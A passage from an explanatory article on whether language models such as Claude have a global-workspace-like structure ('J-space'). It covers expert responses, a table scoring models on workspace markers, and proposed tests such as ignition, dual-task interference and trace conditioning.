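Three layers that each compute *f* give the same result as three rounds of a loop that computes *f*. Since layers can also differ, the stack can do everything that three rounds of the loop can, and more. People need some processing time before they can report a stimulus, and a model may similarly need some layers before it can report an input. This could explain why J-space is nearly empty in the first third of the network.

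Besides adding rounds of processing, the loops let a concept strengthen the circuits that produced it, as the neuronal theory requires. In a single pass through a 60-layer model, a concept that enters J-space at layer 23 can be broadcast only upward, to the 37 layers above it. It can't return to the circuits that produced it, so it can't strengthen them.

Written reasoning closes this gap, because the model processes each token it writes from the bottom layer up. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this can continue as long as the model keeps writing, but must pass through a narrow channel at every token. People can keep a thought going for many cycles without putting it into words.

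Dehaene and Naccache accept both depth and rereading as partial substitutes, but they still count the lack of self-driven activity as a key difference. A resting brain is always active, and its spontaneous patterns change in sleep and under anaesthesia, whereas a language model does nothing until it receives input. The nearest equivalent they find is the stream of words a model produces when someone asks it to talk to itself.

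Models with built-in loops could help settle how much this matters. Rahbar tested one, Huginn, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly, and found a steepness of 234.8 across repetitions and 111.0 across depth. These figures are as hard to interpret as the others. A more useful experiment would apply the Jacobian lens to such a model and check whether a concept that has entered J-space grows stronger with each repetition while competing concepts weaken.

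### A universal solution or a shared memory

Dehaene and Naccache call the paper a landmark. They find it most interesting that nobody designed the structure. They suggest that a global workspace may be a "universal computational solution" to flexible processing, which brains and artificial systems both arrive at when they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing. They expect the brain to have special workspace neurons, but they don't think the model needs them. J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's activity, which they regard as an implementation detail.

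The evidence for universality is thin so far. It comes from brains and one type of AI system, and the two aren't independent, because language models learn from text that people wrote, much of which records people reasoning step by step. A similar structure in a network trained only on chess games or protein sequences would be stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues think J-space may consist of words because words are all the model can produce. If so, they predict, models that also generate images could develop a visual part.

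Nanda explains the same findings without reference to consciousness. A model that solves a problem in several steps must store the intermediate results somewhere, and the residual stream is all that passes from layer to layer. He calls this store, which uses a format that many circuits share, a working memory. He finds the evidence for it overwhelming. He takes no firm view on whether it is analogous to a global workspace, and he considers the analogy the least interesting of the paper's claims.

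Nanda's explanation, like the theory's own argument about translators, gives no reason to expect a limited capacity or competition for entry. If he is right, the sharing needs no further explanation, and the case for a workspace has to rest on the structural measurements. He is less sure of those measurements. When he and his collaborators compared the layers of Qwen, the middle layers formed two or three overlapping bands rather than the single clean block that Gurnee and colleagues describe in Claude.

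Tait also uses the term "working memory", but as a reason to reject the workspace reading. Something can be both, since keeping information active is one of the jobs that Dehaene and Naccache give the workspace. Tait's real objection is that the models lack loops and competing units.

Tait had assessed language models before Anthropic's paper appeared. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), from January, scores them on six markers of a workspace, mainly from published descriptions of their design. Some of the scores were:

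| Marker | Base transformers | GPT with tools and memory | Claude with tools and memory | CogniPair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that many processes share | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Several independent processes | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong |
| Selection of what enters | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Limited capacity | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Persistence with controlled updates | Absent | Partial | Partial | Strong |
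| Goals that guide selection and action | Absent | Partial | Weak | Strong |

The tools and memory help because they add things a bare model lacks, such as a file that survives the end of a conversation. CogniPair's designers deliberately followed the theory, building a group of specialised agents that share a workspace. Its high scores show that engineers can build such a system, but are not evidence about whether one would form by itself. Claude with tools scores lower on independent processes than base transformers do without them, which is odd because the system with tools contains a transformer.

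Anthropic's results are relevant to two of the low scores for base models. The word lists suggest that capacity is limited, and a question's effect on what enters J-space suggests that goals guide selection. The results don't affect the score for persistence, because J-space carries nothing over to the next conversation.

### Tests that could settle it

Dehaene and Naccache proposed that Anthropic give Claude the tests psychologists use to study conscious access in people. To test for ignition, they would show the same picture at increasing contrast to a model that accepts images. J-space contents should then switch on abruptly, while activity in the earlier layers grows smoothly. This would test whether a content enters the J-space at all, which the blends of two countries did not. Researchers would need to find the threshold for each picture separately to avoid the error that van Rooyen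 describes.

A workspace with limited capacity should also perform worse when it handles two things at once. In a preliminary test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on two subjects. Citrus fruits and farm animals showed little sign of competing. At tokens where one subject appeared in the lens, the other appeared 46% of the time, compared with 53% when the team paired readings from separate prompts. For citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2, the figures were 9% and 29%. The fruit and the answer tended to appear at different tokens, and the answer appeared at some point in 72% of responses, down from 95% when the calculation was the only task.

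A calculation seems to keep other contents out of a token, while two thoughts that involve no calculation can share one. This differs from the general bottleneck that workspace theorists describe in people, and may fit Musslick and Cohen's account better, in which tasks interfere only if they use the same representations. Asking the model to do pairs of calculations at once, some similar and some very different, would help to tell these explanations apart. The model should also have to state both answers, because the experiment so far measured only what the lens showed.

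The third test is modelled on trace conditioning, in which people have to link two events across a gap. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence beginning with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report that ablating J-space made the model worse at longer gaps but left its performance intact when the two words were adjacent. They regard this as very promising. However, longer gaps may simply be harder, in which case almost any damage would reduce performance on them more. Researchers could check for this by ablating random directions of the same size, or by making the adjacent pairs as hard to learn as the separated ones.

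The clearest result comes from a test of deliberate avoidance. Removing "France" from the lower workspace layers impaired Claude's ability to avoid the country but not its ability to name it, which is strong evidence that the model uses this representation for control. But avoiding France also takes an extra step, which could explain the difference. The experiment also concerns one concept at a time, so it supports a privileged set of representations more than a stream.

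Dehaene and Naccache also ask whether J-space registers confidence and mistakes, which would be a sign of self-monitoring. The word "damn" appeared in the lens when Claude failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, which hints at such monitoring.

None of these tests checks for modules. Researchers could do so by picking a group of circuits with a recognisable job, such as tracking line length, and blocking only its access to J-space. If the group is a module in the theory's sense, it should still break lines in the right place, but the model should no longer be able to use the length in a task it has never practised. The swap test that He and Wu developed for small networks could then show whether the circuits that receive a message combine it with their own information or merely pass it on.
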